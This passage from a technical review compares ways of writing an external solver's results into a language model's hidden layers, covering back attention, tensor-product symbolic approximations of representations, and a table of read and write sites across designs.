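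The baseline is the unmodified model, so some of the gain may come from training on these kinds of questions rather than from the route back to layer 6. A fairer baseline would train the same number of weights without that route. Even so, the results suggest that one write site can help with multi-step tasks if it is low enough and receives the right information. Yu and colleagues think back attention at two or more layers might do better, but leave this to future work.

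### Writing results in the model's own format

A solver's answer might disturb later layers less if it resembled the vectors the model itself produces. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, offer a way to find such vectors. They try to replace a network's hidden representation with a formula built from symbols, and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

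The formula pairs fillers with roles. In the number 16, for example, the fillers could be the digits 1 and 6, and the roles the tens and ones places. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The formula adds up the tables and converts the sum into a single vector:

W(f_1 ⊗ r_tens + f_6 ⊗ r_ones) + b

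Training adjusts the filler and role vectors, W and b until the result is as close as possible to the network's own representation.

The formula is closely related to the algebra in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's solver. Their binding operation multiplies the same pairs of entries, then sums the products in groups to keep the vector short. This summing and their decoder are both linear, so the vector the decoder writes for 16 has McCoy and colleagues' form, with b equal to zero. But McCoy and colleagues fit the vectors to the network's own representations, while the last stage of training the decoder rewards only the correct output.

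McCoy and colleagues found that such formulas closely approximate representations in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They studied one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. In most cases, the model's behaviour changed little when the formula's output replaced the original representation. The formulas also worked for new combinations. For example, one fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject could still represent a sentence in which it was.

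They could also edit the symbols. In one example, they took the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and moved "clever" from the role of the subject's adjective to that of the object's. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which is causal evidence that it uses the structure.

For a solver with several decoders, one could fit a formula at each chosen layer and use it to write 16 in a form close to the model's own. The formula may match the model's vectors less well in deeper layers because, like the layer 17 decoder, it gives a digit in a given place the same vector whatever the other digits are. Treating a whole number as one filler could account for the other digits, but the formula could then no longer build new numbers from digits. Replacing the square in 31 squared mod 45 also requires a solver to supply the new value, whereas moving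 "clever" only rearranges information already in the input.

### Read and write sites compared

The table leaves out McCoy and colleagues' edits, which change a model's own representation and bring in no separate result.

| Design | Reads from | Writes to | Evidence that several write sites beat one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer through several decoders (Dhanraj) | One layer | Last position, at several layers | None, because nobody has built it |
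| Square early, answer late (hypothetical) | One layer | A different result at each of two layers | None, because nobody has built it |
| Gated calculator (Dietz and Klakow) | Layer 1, all positions in the question | Layer 1, every later position | None; early layers did best among single sites |
| *OccamLLM* | Hidden states | The output, in place of the model's next token | None; the result passes through no later layers |
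| TransNAR (*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*) | A graph version of the problem | Cross-attention layers between the model's own | None from the comparison with a plain transformer |
| Flamingo | Images and video | Cross-attention at every layer or at intervals | Yes on image and video tasks, but with more trained weights |
| Automaton state (Mohri) | Input tokens | Every layer, at every position | None from the comparison with a standard transformer |
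| Back attention (Yu and colleagues) | All layers from the write layer up | One lower layer | None; layer 6 did best among single sites |
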